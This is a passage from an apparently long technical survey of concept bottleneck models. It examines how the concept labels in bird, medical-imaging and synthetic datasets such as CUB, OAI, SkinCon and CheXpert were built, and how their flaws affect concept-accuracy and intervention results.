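Koh and colleagues trained their models on these 112 concepts and compared them with a standard network that went straight from photograph to species.

| Model | Species accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| CBM, sequential | 75.7% | 96.6% |
| CBM, joint | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| Standard network | 82.5% | 90.7% (linear probe) |

The joint model came within about two and a half points of the standard network and predicted nearly every concept correctly, which looked encouraging. However, its concept predictions were scored against the species' list, not against what a worker saw in the photograph. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, but they set the pattern for later papers, which report the same two accuracies on the same processed labels.

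Caltech warns on the dataset's website that some of the photographs also appear in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers commonly use to pretrain networks. Koh and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so its pretraining may have included some of the test photographs, which could inflate the species accuracies. This matters less when comparing two models with the same pretraining.

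### How often the two kinds of label agree

In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues compared the class-level labels with the workers' original answers for the same 112 concepts. Their measure is simple:

agreement = (image–concept pairs with the same value in both sets) ÷ (all image–concept pairs)

For the marsh crow's "black wing", the two sets of labels agree in 35 of 60 cases, or 58%. Over the whole dataset, they agree in about 82%. Many of these matches are easy ones, where an unusual colour is marked absent in both sets. Koh and colleagues count about nine "absent" labels for every "present" one for the average concept.

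When Saralajew and colleagues kept only the answers with the highest certainty, they lost about 45% of the pairs, and agreement rose only to about 84%. Workers' uncertainty is therefore not the main reason for the conflicts, and the researchers give three other causes.

A photograph may not show every concept on its species' list. The bird's pose, a branch or low resolution can hide a leg or a tail, while the list still includes that part's colour. Agreement is lowest for tails and fine details of shape, and highest for overall colour and size.

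Voting itself causes other conflicts because it removes real variation within a species. When males and females have different plumage, both get the label that fits the sex photographed more often.

The third cause is worker error. In one example from Saralajew and colleagues, a worker described a bird's body and tail even though the photograph shows only its head.

In 64–65% of the conflicts, the worker saw a concept that the species' list marks as absent. These conflicts make up about 12 of every 100 pairs. In about 6 of every 100, the list includes a concept that the worker did not mark. A part hidden in one photograph directly produces only this rarer kind of conflict, but hidden parts can also produce the more common kind by changing the vote. If a species has orange legs and 35 of its 60 photographs hide them, at most 25 workers can have reported orange legs. The vote then records orange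 legs as absent, and each correct sighting counts as a conflict. The published figures do not separate this effect from differences in plumage or from plain mistakes.

### A perfect score from the species alone

The shared lists make the lookup trick possible for all 112 concepts, because a network that recognises the species can reach 100% concept accuracy. The network could learn the lists just as well if each species' list were replaced with the results of 112 coin tosses.

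A model that predicted exactly what the workers saw would match the class-level labels on only about 82% of pairs. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can score well above 82% only by predicting concepts that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph. Their own CBM and CEM both reached a concept accuracy of about 95%. They also rounded the CEM's concept scores for each photograph to 0 or 1 and compared them with the concept lists of the 200 species. The closest list differed in about 4 of the 112 concepts on average, and it belonged to the right species for 70.5% of the photographs.

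Testing against the workers' original answers seems an obvious remedy, but it does not work well either. Saralajew and colleagues trained models on each kind of label and tested them on both:

| Trained on | Tested on | CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-level | Class-level | 94.6% | 94.9% |
| Class-level | Instance-level | 81.1% | 81.2% |
| Instance-level | Instance-level | 80.0% | 79.8% |
| Instance-level | Class-level | 84.1% | 84.1% |

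On the instance-level labels, models trained on the species lists did slightly better than models trained on the workers' answers. A model that only reproduced the species list would score about 82% on these labels. Concept accuracy therefore cannot distinguish a model that bases its predictions on the wing from one that bases them on the species, with either set of labels. Distinguishing them requires a test of grounding.

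The species lists also affect tests of correction. Koh and colleagues corrected concepts by inserting the values from the species' list, and used 0 for anything not visible in the photograph. They called the results optimistic, because the method assumes that experts never make mistakes and that all birds of a species look alike. A tester who corrects enough concepts also gives the model most of the list, which is enough to identify the species. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) corrected every concept this way, and species accuracy reached 99.8%. Such a rise shows that f can identify species from the lists, but it would occur even if g had never learned to recognize a wing.

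### How much the true labels say about the species

Saralajew and colleagues also measured how well the concepts alone identify a bird. They trained logistic regression, a small neural network and a method based on decision trees on the workers' answers for the 112 concepts, without the photographs. The neural network did best and named the right species 37.5% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5%, so the answers are informative, but papers commonly report 70% or more for CBMs on CUB. In the same study, the CBM reached 72.6% and the CEM 76.9% with class-level labels. Even with instance-level labels, they reached 58.2% and 67.5%.

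The 37.5% is a reference point that a model can exceed, for two reasons that Saralajew and colleagues give. The labels contain one worker's mistakes, so a model that detects the concepts more accurately than the worker did has better information to use. Binary labels also leave out degree, such as how curved a beak is, which a concept score can legitimately reflect. The amount of data probably matters too, since the standard split leaves only about 24 training photographs per species, few for learning 200 species from noisy labels.

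The extra accuracy of a CBM that scores 72% may therefore come from the concepts. The gap is still too wide to assume this without checking, and Saralajew and colleagues look for the source of the extra accuracy with probes fitted to the concept scores.

The two kinds of label also explain why recent papers seem to disagree about whether CUB is complete, meaning that its concepts determine the species. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) treats it as complete, while Saralajew and colleagues call it incomplete. CUB is complete with the class-level labels, because each species has a different list, but the workers' answers for the same 112 concepts identify the species of fewer than four in ten birds.

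### For and against the vote

Koh and colleagues had good reason to use a vote, because a single answer from a non-expert is unreliable and the errors partly cancel out over many photographs of the same species. If a few workers label a red belly "rufous", the result is still "red". They knew that voting ignores hidden parts and differences of sex and age, but judged that birds of one species mostly share the same attributes.

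The last row of the table above gives them some support. Models trained on the workers' answers matched the class-level labels more often (84.1%) than they matched workers' answers outside the training data (about 80%). Random mistakes cannot be predicted from a photograph, so a network tends to learn the usual answer, which is also what a vote produces. Saralajew and colleagues take the result as a sign that both sets of labels describe the same underlying attributes. The same result would be expected if the networks had recognised the species and given its typical features, so it does not show that they looked at the right parts.

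The vote gives a reasonable description of a species, which may be enough for training a bird classifier. But an explanation is about one photograph. If the explanation for a model's answer is a black wing, a tester needs to know whether the bird in that photograph has a visible black wing, and the vote has overwritten the only record of that. The noisy original answers are therefore the better starting point for testing explanations, preferably with the visibility marks and a check by hand.

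CUB's README also describes a less drastic summary, a separate file that gives the percentage of the time people judged each attribute present in each species. The marsh crow's "black wing" would have a value near 58 instead of 1, so a tester can see that the attribute varies or is hard to see. Every photograph of a species still gets the same values.

### AwA2: attributes only for the whole class

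A tester can go back to the workers' answers with CUB, but not with Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2). Marcou and colleagues describe AwA2 as containing 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with a single profile of 85 concepts for each kind.

AwA2 therefore has the lookup problem for every label. It has no instance-level labels, so nobody can calculate how often its labels match the photographs or repeat the 37.5% experiment. To test whether a "tail" score responds to visible tails, a tester would first have to label which photographs show them. AwA2 is larger than CUB and its classes are easier to tell apart, so it is useful for comparing task accuracy, but high concept accuracy on it is very little evidence that a model recognizes what individual photographs show.

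### Training on wrong labels

Park and colleagues used CUB and AwA2 to study how wrong concept labels affect a CBM. They flipped each concept label with a fixed probability, trained the model on the altered labels, and measured how much the errors harmed it.

| Labels flipped | CUB species accuracy | CUB concept accuracy | CUB species accuracy after correcting all concepts | AwA2 class accuracy |
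|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 50.4% | 91.6% | 95.7% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 53.1% | 41.9% |

Flipping 10% of the concept labels lowered species accuracy on CUB by 16.6 points. Wrong species labels lowered it far less, and adding them to the wrong concept labels made hardly any difference. Accuracy fell less on AwA2, perhaps because random errors average out better over its nearly 750 photographs per class than over CUB's 60.

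With 40% of the labels flipped, the CUB model still got 85% of the concepts right but almost none of the species. Accuracy fell to 39.6% on about 23% of the concepts and stayed at 98.6% on the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that mattered most to the prediction were all among that 23%.

When a concept is rare, random errors can easily create more wrong "present" labels than there are correct ones. Suppose a concept is present in 10 of 100 photographs. Flipping 40% of the labels leaves 6 of the 10 "present" labels correct and changes 36 of the 90 "absent" labels to "present". Only 6 of the 42 photographs now labelled "present" show the concept.

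These results do not apply directly to the 18% of pairs on which CUB's two sets of labels conflict. Park and colleagues' 0% row uses the class-level labels, so it already includes those conflicts, and the model does well there. The flips are random and differ between photographs of the same species, whereas an error made by the vote is the same for all 60 photographs, so a network can learn it. The experiment therefore shows how much CBMs on CUB depend on consistent labels, rather than on labels that are true of each photograph.

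Some wrong labels also arise during training. Researchers commonly crop each photograph at random to give the network more varied images. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* that a crop can remove the part that a concept label describes. If the crop cuts off the tail, the network still has to output the tail's colour using only the rest of the picture. Careful labelling of the full photographs would not prevent this.

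Both groups propose training methods to reduce the effect of label errors, but neither method can identify which labels are wrong. Penaloza and colleagues' method draws a concept value at random from the model's current prediction and adjusts the model only when that value differs from the label. On average, this multiplies the usual adjustment by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the labelled value. The method did better than the standard training rule on three real datasets, with and without added errors. Park and colleagues use a method that favours solutions less sensitive to small changes in the network's weights. It raised species accuracy on CUB from 74.3% to 79.0% with the original labels and from 50.4% to 54.2% with 20% of labels flipped, so most of the loss from flipping remained.

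### A user study that had to choose its photographs

This problem matters in practice when people have to use the explanations. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), Bogani, Debole and colleagues asked 342 participants to tell Le Conte's sparrow from the similar Savannah sparrow, with different amounts of help from a CBM. The model used six CUB concepts, such as "striped breast" and "white throat". Given the true class-level values of these six concepts, the model's second half classified all 59 test photographs of the two species correctly.

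Bogani and colleagues narrowed the 59 photographs to a pool of 20 by keeping only those in which every relevant body part was clearly visible and checking the concept labels by hand. A bird seen from behind would still have the label "striped breast", and participants could not have judged whether the model was right. They also avoided concepts that seemed too subjective, such as the main colour of the body. They explain these precautions by saying that CUB assigns its concepts per species, which is true of the processed version but not of the original. This shows how far the processed version has replaced the original.

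On these photographs, participants named the right species 73% of the time without help, 79% when they saw the model's answer, 82% when they also saw its concepts, and 83% when they could change the concepts. They changed 33% of the concept values the model got wrong and only 5% of those it got right. People can evidently check bird concepts when the parts are visible, though the study does not show how well they would do so on ordinary CUB photographs.

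Bogani and colleagues renamed several concepts to make them easier for participants to understand, but two of the new names changed the meaning. "Brown crown", which describes the colour of the top of the head, became "crested head", which the instructions defined as a raised tuft of feathers. The label for the nape, the back of the neck, became one for the eyebrow. The model had learned these two concepts from CUB's labels for crown and nape colour, so a participant who looked for a tuft and corrected "crested head" was changing the model's score for a brown crown.

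## Medical images: knee X-rays, skin lesions and chest X-rays

Medical concept labels usually describe one patient's image, whereas CUB's usual labels describe a species. The medical labels come from radiologists and dermatologists, or from software that extracts them from radiologists' reports. Expert labels cost more than crowd labels, so dataset builders reduce the labeling work in ways that affect what a test can show.

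### Ten concepts for a knee

The Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI) follows people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of developing it. Koh and colleagues used X-rays from the first visit and from four yearly follow-ups. Their dataset has 36,369 entries from 4,172 patients, where an entry is one knee at one visit. The task label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of how severe the arthritis looks on an X-ray, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

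The ten concepts are all ordinal, and they describe three kinds of change:

- **Joint space narrowing.** Cartilage doesn't show on an X-ray, so a healthy knee has a dark gap between the thigh bone (femur) and the shin bone (tibia). The gap narrows as the cartilage wears away. Radiologists grade it on the inner and the outer side of the knee, which gives two concepts.
- **Bone spurs (osteophytes).** These bony outgrowths form at the edges of the joint. Radiologists grade them in four places: the inner and outer sides of the femur and of the tibia.
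- **Sclerosis.** Bone under the joint surface hardens and looks whiter. Radiologists grade it in the same four places.

OAI recorded 18 such concepts. Koh and colleagues dropped the eight that were absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays: cysts in four places, worn-away bone in two, and calcium deposits in the cartilage in two. The models could not learn these from so few examples, and including them made the grade predictions worse. Schwalbe's survey gives the number of knee concepts as 18 in its text and as 10, the number the models used, in its table.

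The filter makes sense for training a CBM but is unnecessary for fitting CAVs. A concept present in 2% of the 21,340 training X-rays would still have more than 400 examples, far more than a CAV usually requires.

### Who read the X-rays

Two radiologists gave each X-ray a Kellgren-Lawrence grade. A third stepped in if they disagreed on whether the grade was below 2, or on whether the knee had changed between visits. For other disagreements, the senior radiologist's grade was used. Two radiologists also assessed joint space narrowing, and a third settled disagreements about the direction of change.

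OAI used a single radiologist for bone spurs and sclerosis. Eight of the ten concepts therefore have only one reading per knee, so the labels can't be used to estimate how often a second expert would have agreed. This is probably why Skirzyński and colleagues could not check the dataset for noise.

To save work, OAI recorded bone spurs and sclerosis only for participants who had a grade of at least 2 in either knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues filled in zeros for everyone else, as an earlier study had done. This left almost nothing to distinguish grade 0 from grade 1, so they merged the two and renumbered the scale from 0 to 3.

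The filled-in zeros all belong to people who never reached grade 2, so these knees have the merged grade 0. Part of the link between concepts and grade in this dataset therefore comes from the decision about which knees to read.

Some narrowing grades have a fractional part, such as 1.4. Koh and colleagues dropped it because it represents change over time, which a single X-ray cannot show.

### Results on the knee set

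| Model | Grade error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| CBM, sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| CBM, joint | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 (linear probe) |

Both columns are root mean square errors. The grade error is on the 0 to 3 grade scale. Koh and colleagues rescaled each concept to have a standard deviation of one, so a model that always guessed the average would have a concept error of about 1.

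The joint CBM was slightly more accurate than the standard network on the knee X-rays, whereas on CUB the bottleneck had reduced accuracy somewhat. The sequential CBM trained on about a quarter of the X-rays matched the standard network trained on all of them. The linear probes again recovered the concepts less well than the CBM, with an average correlation with the radiologists' values of 0.72 rather than 0.84.

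Koh and colleagues corrected the concepts in a fixed order, starting with the one whose correction had helped most on a separate set of patients. The first two corrections lowered the grade error to about 0.3, as noted earlier. When all ten were corrected, the independent CBM did best, because its second half had learned from true concept values. Most of the corrected values came from one radiologist, so the gain gives a rough idea of what one radiologist could add. Koh and colleagues say that showing this properly would require studies with real users.

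These results look better than anything on CUB, but the task favours concept models because radiologists use the same features to assign the grade. Roughly, grade 2 means definite bone spurs, grade 3 adds clear narrowing, and grade 4 means severe narrowing with marked sclerosis. The concepts therefore cover the task well partly because of how the grade is defined, and someone who corrects them is supplying most of that definition.

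In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) measured how well the ten concepts predict the grade. A predictor given only the radiologists' ten values had an error of 0.16, compared with 0.42 for the joint CBM, so most of the CBM's error must come from predicting the concepts from the X-ray. The same ten concepts may not be enough to predict a label defined in another way, such as how much pain the patient feels.

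Margeloiu and colleagues also used the knee set to detect leakage by training models with one concept at a time. A model that learns only the concept should predict the grade about as well as the true concept value does.

| Input to the grade prediction | Grade error, lowest to highest of the ten concepts |
|---|---|
| One true concept value | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| One concept score, independent CBM | 0.58 to 0.79 |
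| One concept score, sequential CBM | 0.56 to 0.76 |
| One concept score, joint CBM | 0.44 to 0.50 |

With only one concept, the joint CBM predicts the grade far better than the concept's true value would allow. In one case, predicting the grade from the true value gives an error of 0.80, while using the joint model's score for the same concept gives 0.44, close to the result with all ten concepts. The score must therefore contain information about the grade that the concept lacks. The same comparison would work on any dataset with instance-level labels, but it is especially clear here because a single knee concept is a fairly weak predictor of the grade.

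### Dermoscopic criteria: PH2 and Derm7pt

Two older skin datasets, PH2 and Derm7pt, also take their concepts from a diagnostic routine. Both concern melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and contain dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a lit magnifier held against the skin. PH2 has 200 images, with seven attributes and an outline of each lesion. Derm7pt has 1,011 lesions with seven criteria. Skirzyński and colleagues count 2,022 images in Derm7pt because each lesion also has an ordinary photograph.

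Derm7pt's criteria form the seven-point checklist, which includes an irregular pigment network, irregular streaks, and irregular dots. Three criteria count two points each and four count one, and doctors suspect melanoma when the total is three or more. As with the knee X-rays, experts chose the concepts because they help with one decision. Skirzyński and colleagues mark the concepts in both sets as subjective, since doctors can reasonably differ on whether streaks are irregular.

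Both sets are small, and a rare criterion in PH2 may have only a handful of examples. *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) points out that neither set includes dark skin, so a good result on them is not evidence that a concept score works on darker skin. Some researchers use the two sets as probe data for CAVs. SCDB is a synthetic set whose shapes imitate the difficulties of lesion images.

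### SkinCon: 48 words for describing skin

SkinCon labels photographs with 48 concepts, which Daneshjou and colleagues took from the vocabulary that dermatologists use to describe any skin problem. Examples include papule (a small raised spot), plaque (a wider raised area) and erythema (redness). The main part consists of 3,230 photographs from Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection that other researchers had gathered from two online atlases. The second part applies the same concepts to the 656 photographs of Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), where a biopsy confirmed every diagnosis.

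Two dermatologists agreed on the list of concepts, and one dermatologist with six years' experience then labelled the images. The labelling screen listed all 48 terms without detailed definitions, because dermatologists learn them in training. The labeller could also mark poor images "do not use", which removed 460 photographs.

Some definitions depend on size. A plaque must be more than 1 cm across, and a raised lesion counts as a nodule at 1 cm in height. Many photographs have nothing to show scale, so Daneshjou and colleagues expect some noise in these labels.

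They checked the labels twice. In the first check, another dermatologist reviewed 323 images with their existing labels and agreed with 1,056 of the 1,082 concepts marked present, or 97.6%. This check could reveal concepts the first dermatologist had wrongly marked, but not ones they had missed. People also tend to accept an answer they have already been shown.

In the second check, two dermatologists labelled 956 images from scratch and agreed with SkinCon's labels 94% of the time, or 92% for the Fitzpatrick images. As with CelebA's rare attributes, chance alone produces high agreement, because an average image has only about three of the 48 concepts. Two people labelling at random, at SkinCon's rates, would match on about 92% of all values. Daneshjou and colleagues do not say whether their figure counts matches on absent concepts. If it does, it is very weak evidence of agreement beyond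 chance, and a tester would need the figures for each concept.

Most of the concepts are also rare. Redness appears in 2,139 of the Fitzpatrick images, plaques in 1,967 and papules in 1,170, but "blue", "gray" and "burrow" appear in only five each. Daneshjou and colleagues found that the accuracy of their CAVs stopped improving at around 50 examples, so they used only the 22 concepts with at least that many. Most later work does the same, so a paper that uses SkinCon usually tests fewer than half of its concepts.

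Daneshjou and colleagues fitted CAVs on the dataset's Fitzpatrick images and used them to turn DeepDerm, a network that separates benign from malignant lesions, into a post-hoc CBM. They tested it on the dataset's DDI images because DeepDerm had seen some of the Fitzpatrick images in training. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, where 0.5 is chance. The post-hoc CBM reached 0.639 and the original network 0.595, so the concepts explain a weak classifier.

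Ulcers and visible small blood vessels counted towards "malignant", as a dermatologist would expect. Scars counted towards "benign", although some cancers return next to the scar from an earlier operation. Daneshjou and colleagues suspect that the images include few such cases. If so, the weight for scars fits the dataset but is unreliable for diagnosis.

### Redness on dark skin

Dermatologists grade skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, from I (palest) to VI (darkest). Of SkinCon's 3,230 main images, 1,524 show types I and II, 1,198 show III and IV, 424 show V and VI, and 84 have no grade. DDI is more even, with 208, 241 and 207 images in the same three groups.

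Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026), in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, audited the labels by skin tone. They first removed near-duplicate photographs, which cut the 3,230 images to 2,217 and the dark-skinned ones to 242. For each concept they then estimated an odds ratio within the same disease:

odds ratio = odds of the label on dark skin ÷ odds of the label on light skin

The odds are p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the share of images with the label. Comparing the two groups within a disease keeps differences in their mix of diseases from affecting the result.

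The odds ratio for redness was 0.17. If 60% of the light-skinned images of a given disease had the redness label, about 20% of the dark-skinned ones would have it. The ratio was 6.2 for darkened patches and 4.5 for lightened patches, so these labels appeared more often on dark skin. Papules and scale, which do not depend on colour, showed no clear difference. A second set of skin-tone grades gave similar results.

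Redness has less contrast against dark skin, so the labelling dermatologist probably missed some of it. The pigment results are harder to interpret because inflammation leaves dark patches more often on darker skin, so part of that difference may be real. Li and colleagues tried to confirm the missing redness with SkinCAP, a set of captions that dermatologists checked, but only 109 images were suitable and the result was inconclusive. Those dermatologists had also seen only the photographs, so they may have missed the same signs.

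A model learns the pattern, whatever its cause. Li and colleagues trained a type of CEM on the labels without giving it the skin tone, and its redness predictions on new images had an odds ratio of 0.25. This model would score higher on concept accuracy by missing redness wherever SkinCon's labels omit it. A doctor who corrects the concepts from the same photograph may not notice the problem either.

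Software for finding label errors did not help find missing redness labels. Li and colleagues tested whether three such methods could pick out, among images that SkinCon labels as not red, those whose SkinCAP captions mention redness. The methods had AUCs of 0.48, 0.63 and 0.65, while a simple ranking by how often SkinCon labels each disease as red reached 0.72 without using the images. Two of the methods flag labels that differ from a trained model's predictions, so they miss an omitted redness label when the model has also learned to overlook faint redness. One of these two flagged "redness present" as a likely error about three to four times as often on dark skin as on light, so deleting the flagged labels would have widened the gap between skin tones.

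The evidence comes from one dataset with few images of dark skin, and it doesn't show which labels are wrong. It is still strong enough that researchers should also report SkinCon results separately for each skin tone.

### CheXpert: labels taken from written reports

CheXpert contains 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital, far more than a few specialists could label by hand. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) therefore wrote software that extracts 14 labels from the radiologists' existing reports. Twelve of the labels are medical problems. The other two are "support devices", such as tubes and pacemakers, and "no finding".

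The software works in three steps:

1. It searches the report's summary for phrases that radiologists had listed for each finding.
2. It applies rules to each mention to decide whether the text affirms the finding, denies it or leaves it uncertain.
3. It combines the mentions into one value per finding. One clear positive makes the finding present. Without a positive, an uncertain mention makes it uncertain, and otherwise a denial makes it absent. A finding that the summary never mentions gets a blank.

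In the invented summary "Small left pleural effusion. Cannot exclude pneumothorax. No consolidation" the software marks effusion as present, pneumothorax as uncertain and consolidation as absent, and leaves nearly all the other findings blank. It checks for "cannot exclude" before "exclude", because matching "exclude" first would mark pneumothorax as absent.

Two radiologists labelled 1,000 reports by hand to test the software. Irvin and colleagues scored it by F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1. The software averaged 0.95 for detecting mentions of a finding, 0.90 for detecting denials and 0.77 for detecting uncertainty, but it scored only 0.29 on uncertain mentions of lung opacity. Researchers later applied it to MIMIC-CXR, a larger collection from another hospital. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*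 (2019) describes a similar check on 687 of those reports, which a radiologist labelled by hand. That sample contained no uncertain mentions of lung opacity, so it could not test the category where the software had scored lowest.

These checks compare the software's labels with the report text, which doesn't list everything an X-ray shows. Radiologists write to answer a colleague's question, so they may leave out a known or harmless finding. They may also compare the image with an earlier one. For example, "Heart size is stable" could describe a normal or an enlarged heart, and the software labels it uncertain.

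### From four values to two

The datasheet by Garbin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2021), *Structured dataset documentation*, gives the share of each value in the training images. Eight of the fourteen findings show how much it varies:

| Finding | Present | Absent | Uncertain | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity (a whitish area) | 47.3% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 47.3% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.2% | 40.4% |
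| Edema (fluid in the lung) | 23.4% | 9.3% | 5.8% | 61.5% |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 14.9% | 0.6% | 15.1% | 69.4% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 8.7% | 25.2% | 1.4% | 64.7% |
| Consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or pus) | 6.6% | 12.6% | 12.4% | 68.4% |
| Fracture | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 94.5% |
| Pneumonia | 2.7% | 1.3% | 8.4% | 87.6% |

Most concept models need each concept labeled present or absent. Irvin and colleagues treated "not mentioned" as absent, and later studies commonly do the same. As a result, nearly 99% of the "absent" labels for fractures come from reports that don't mention fractures.

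Irvin and colleagues compared five ways of handling the uncertain values: ignoring them, counting them all as absent, counting them all as present, replacing them with a first model's predictions, and training the network to predict "uncertain" as a third answer. The best choice depended on the finding. For atelectasis, counting them as present gave an AUC of 0.858, and counting them as absent gave 0.811. For consolidation, counting them as present did worst, although the differences were not statistically significant.

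The contrast comes from how radiologists word their reports. They often write "atelectasis versus consolidation", which makes both findings uncertain. When Irvin and colleagues had a panel of radiologists look at such images, the panel often found atelectasis without consolidation.

Concept studies tend to apply the same rule to every finding. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (2026) sets missing values to 0 and uncertain values to 1 for all 13 findings it uses as concepts. On the full training set, this rule would raise the share of images labelled with consolidation from 6.6% to 19%, and about two thirds of those labels would come from uncertain mentions. For pneumonia, three quarters of the labels would come from uncertain mentions, so the positive examples used to fit a pneumonia CAV would mostly be cases in which a radiologist was unsure.

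CheXpert also has two small sets that radiologists labelled from the images. Three radiologists voted on 234 images from 200 patients, and five voted on 668 images from 500 other patients. These labels are much better for measuring concept accuracy, but the smaller set contains no fractures and only one lung lesion, so it is unsuitable for testing those concepts.

The larger set also shows how much experts differ. Irvin and colleagues compared three other radiologists with the panel of five. For an enlarged heart, edema and effusion, their model did better than each of the three alone, but not better than their combined vote. Voting evidently removes errors that single readers make, which suggests that single-reader labels, like those in SkinCon and most of OAI, contain such errors.

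### When the concepts contain the diagnosis

CheXpert does not divide its findings into concepts and task labels. Researchers choose one finding to predict and use others to explain it, and some of these pairs overlap by definition. Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, give the example of a classifier that predicts lung opacity, with edema, consolidation and pneumothorax among the concepts. Consolidation is a kind of lung opacity, and in the radiologists' labels, marking consolidation or atelectasis automatically marks lung opacity too. If a model has learned to infer lung opacity from consolidation, that is not evidence of medical insight, because the inference is true by definition.

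The training labels do not follow this rule. According to the counts in Garbin and colleagues' datasheet, only 38% of the training images labelled with consolidation are also labelled with lung opacity, presumably because a radiologist who has written the specific term doesn't need to add the general one. "Lung opacity" therefore means different things in the report labels and the radiologists' labels, and a concept model trained on the first and tested on the second can lose accuracy because of this difference alone.

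"No finding" has a similar problem. The software assigns it when a report describes no problem as present or uncertain. Using the other 13 findings as concepts, as *Federated Concept-Based Models* does, leaves "no finding" as the obvious task label. If uncertain values count as present, any of the 12 medical concepts rules it out. The concepts don't fully determine the label, because the software also looks for problems outside the 12, but they account for most of it by definition.

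Concepts and diagnoses still overlap somewhat if both come from the same text, even when they have separate names. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) uses 40,083 pairs of an X-ray and its report from MIMIC-CXR, with rules that extract both the 11 concepts and the diagnoses from the same report. A radiologist who suspects pneumonia is likely to mention the signs that support it and leave out unrelated ones. The concept labels will then predict the diagnosis better than the visible signs do. Labeling the concepts from an independent reading of the images would avoid this, but would require the extra work that report labels were meant to save.

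### Newer medical sets

*DermaCon-IN* (Madarkar, Madarkar and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-documented recent addition, a skin dataset of 5,450 clinical photographs of 2,993 patients at outpatient clinics in South India. Board-certified dermatologists provided the labels, which cover 47 lesion concepts, 49 places on the body and more than 240 diagnoses. The team collected the photographs for the dataset, whereas SkinCon reuses pictures from atlases, which tend to show textbook cases.

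Its mix of diseases reflects the clinics. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) counts 2,227 images of infections, 1,592 of inflammatory disorders and 831 of pigment disorders. Every image is labelled for skin tone on both the Fitzpatrick scale and the newer Monk scale, so a tester could repeat Li and colleagues' audit on it. Madarkar and colleagues also include CBMs among their baseline models, so later work can compare against them. The 5,450 images cover over 240 diagnoses, though, so the average diagnosis has fewer than 23 photographs.

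For breast images, recent studies mostly reuse existing collections whose concepts, such as the shape and margin of a mass, come from BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for describing breast scans. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026) uses such labels for ultrasound images and for CBIS-DDSM, a set of mammograms. It keeps only ultrasound images with complete concept labels and a diagnosis confirmed by pathology. The diagnosis, which is the task label, therefore comes from a source independent of the concepts, unlike the task labels in OAI and CheXpert.

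### Cost, access and splitting by patient

Each of these datasets saves expert time in a different way. OAI skipped detailed readings of knees without arthritis, SkinCon relied on one dermatologist for most labels, and CheXpert used existing reports. Koh and colleagues suggest that adding concept labels may cost little when a doctor has to examine the image anyway, and that adding new patients may cost more than adding new labels.

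Another option is to label only some of the images. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) tests a CBM that uses prior knowledge to make up for missing concept labels. With labels for 10% of the data, its average concept AUC on masses in mammograms was 0.74, compared with 0.62 for a standard CBM. The figures were 0.79 and 0.65 for calcium deposits, and 0.64 and 0.60 for lung nodules. General vision-language models, which received no concept labels, scored about 0.50. Experts still have to label the test images so that these scores can be calculated.

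Access to medical images is more restricted than access to bird images. Koh and colleagues could not pass on the knee X-rays, so each research group has to apply for them. CheXpert users must accept a research agreement and download the images themselves, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. SkinCon's labels are free to download, but its photographs are for non-commercial scientific use. A tester can therefore publish code and results for all three datasets, but often not the images readers would need to check an explanation by eye.

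Dividing medical images into training and test data also takes more care, because one patient may appear many times. The knee set has nearly nine entries per patient. If a random split put X-rays of the same knee from different years in both the training and test data, a network could recognise the knee and repeat what it had learned, which would inflate both grade accuracy and concept accuracy. Koh and colleagues avoided this by splitting the data by patient, with 2,456 patients for training, 421 for validation and 1,295 for testing.

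CheXpert's official split also keeps each patient's images in a single subset, which matters because about 15% of its training patients account for half of the images. *Federated Concept-Based Models* keeps only each patient's last study. Selecting one image per study, as the work on MIMIC-CXR reports does, doesn't by itself keep patients separate, because a patient may have several studies.

SkinCon is the hardest to split into training and test sets because its atlas photographs include many near-duplicates. Li and colleagues' clean-up removed 31% of the images, so results from a random split of the original 3,230 are likely to be too high.

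## Synthetic shapes: dSprites and 3dshapes

A program can draw a picture from a few settings, such as an object's shape, size and position, which researchers call factors of variation. It saves these settings with the picture as its concept labels, so no one has to look at the picture to label it. The labels contain none of the mistakes and disagreements that affect CelebA and SkinCon, because a picture drawn with the setting "heart" has the label "heart".

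dSprites and 3dshapes are two synthetic datasets often used to test concept methods. dSprites shows a flat white shape on a black background, and 3dshapes shows a coloured solid object against a wall and a floor. Each dataset has exactly one 64 × 64 pixel image for every combination of its settings.

| Factor | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 3 (square, ellipse, heart) | 4 (cube, cylinder, sphere, pill) |
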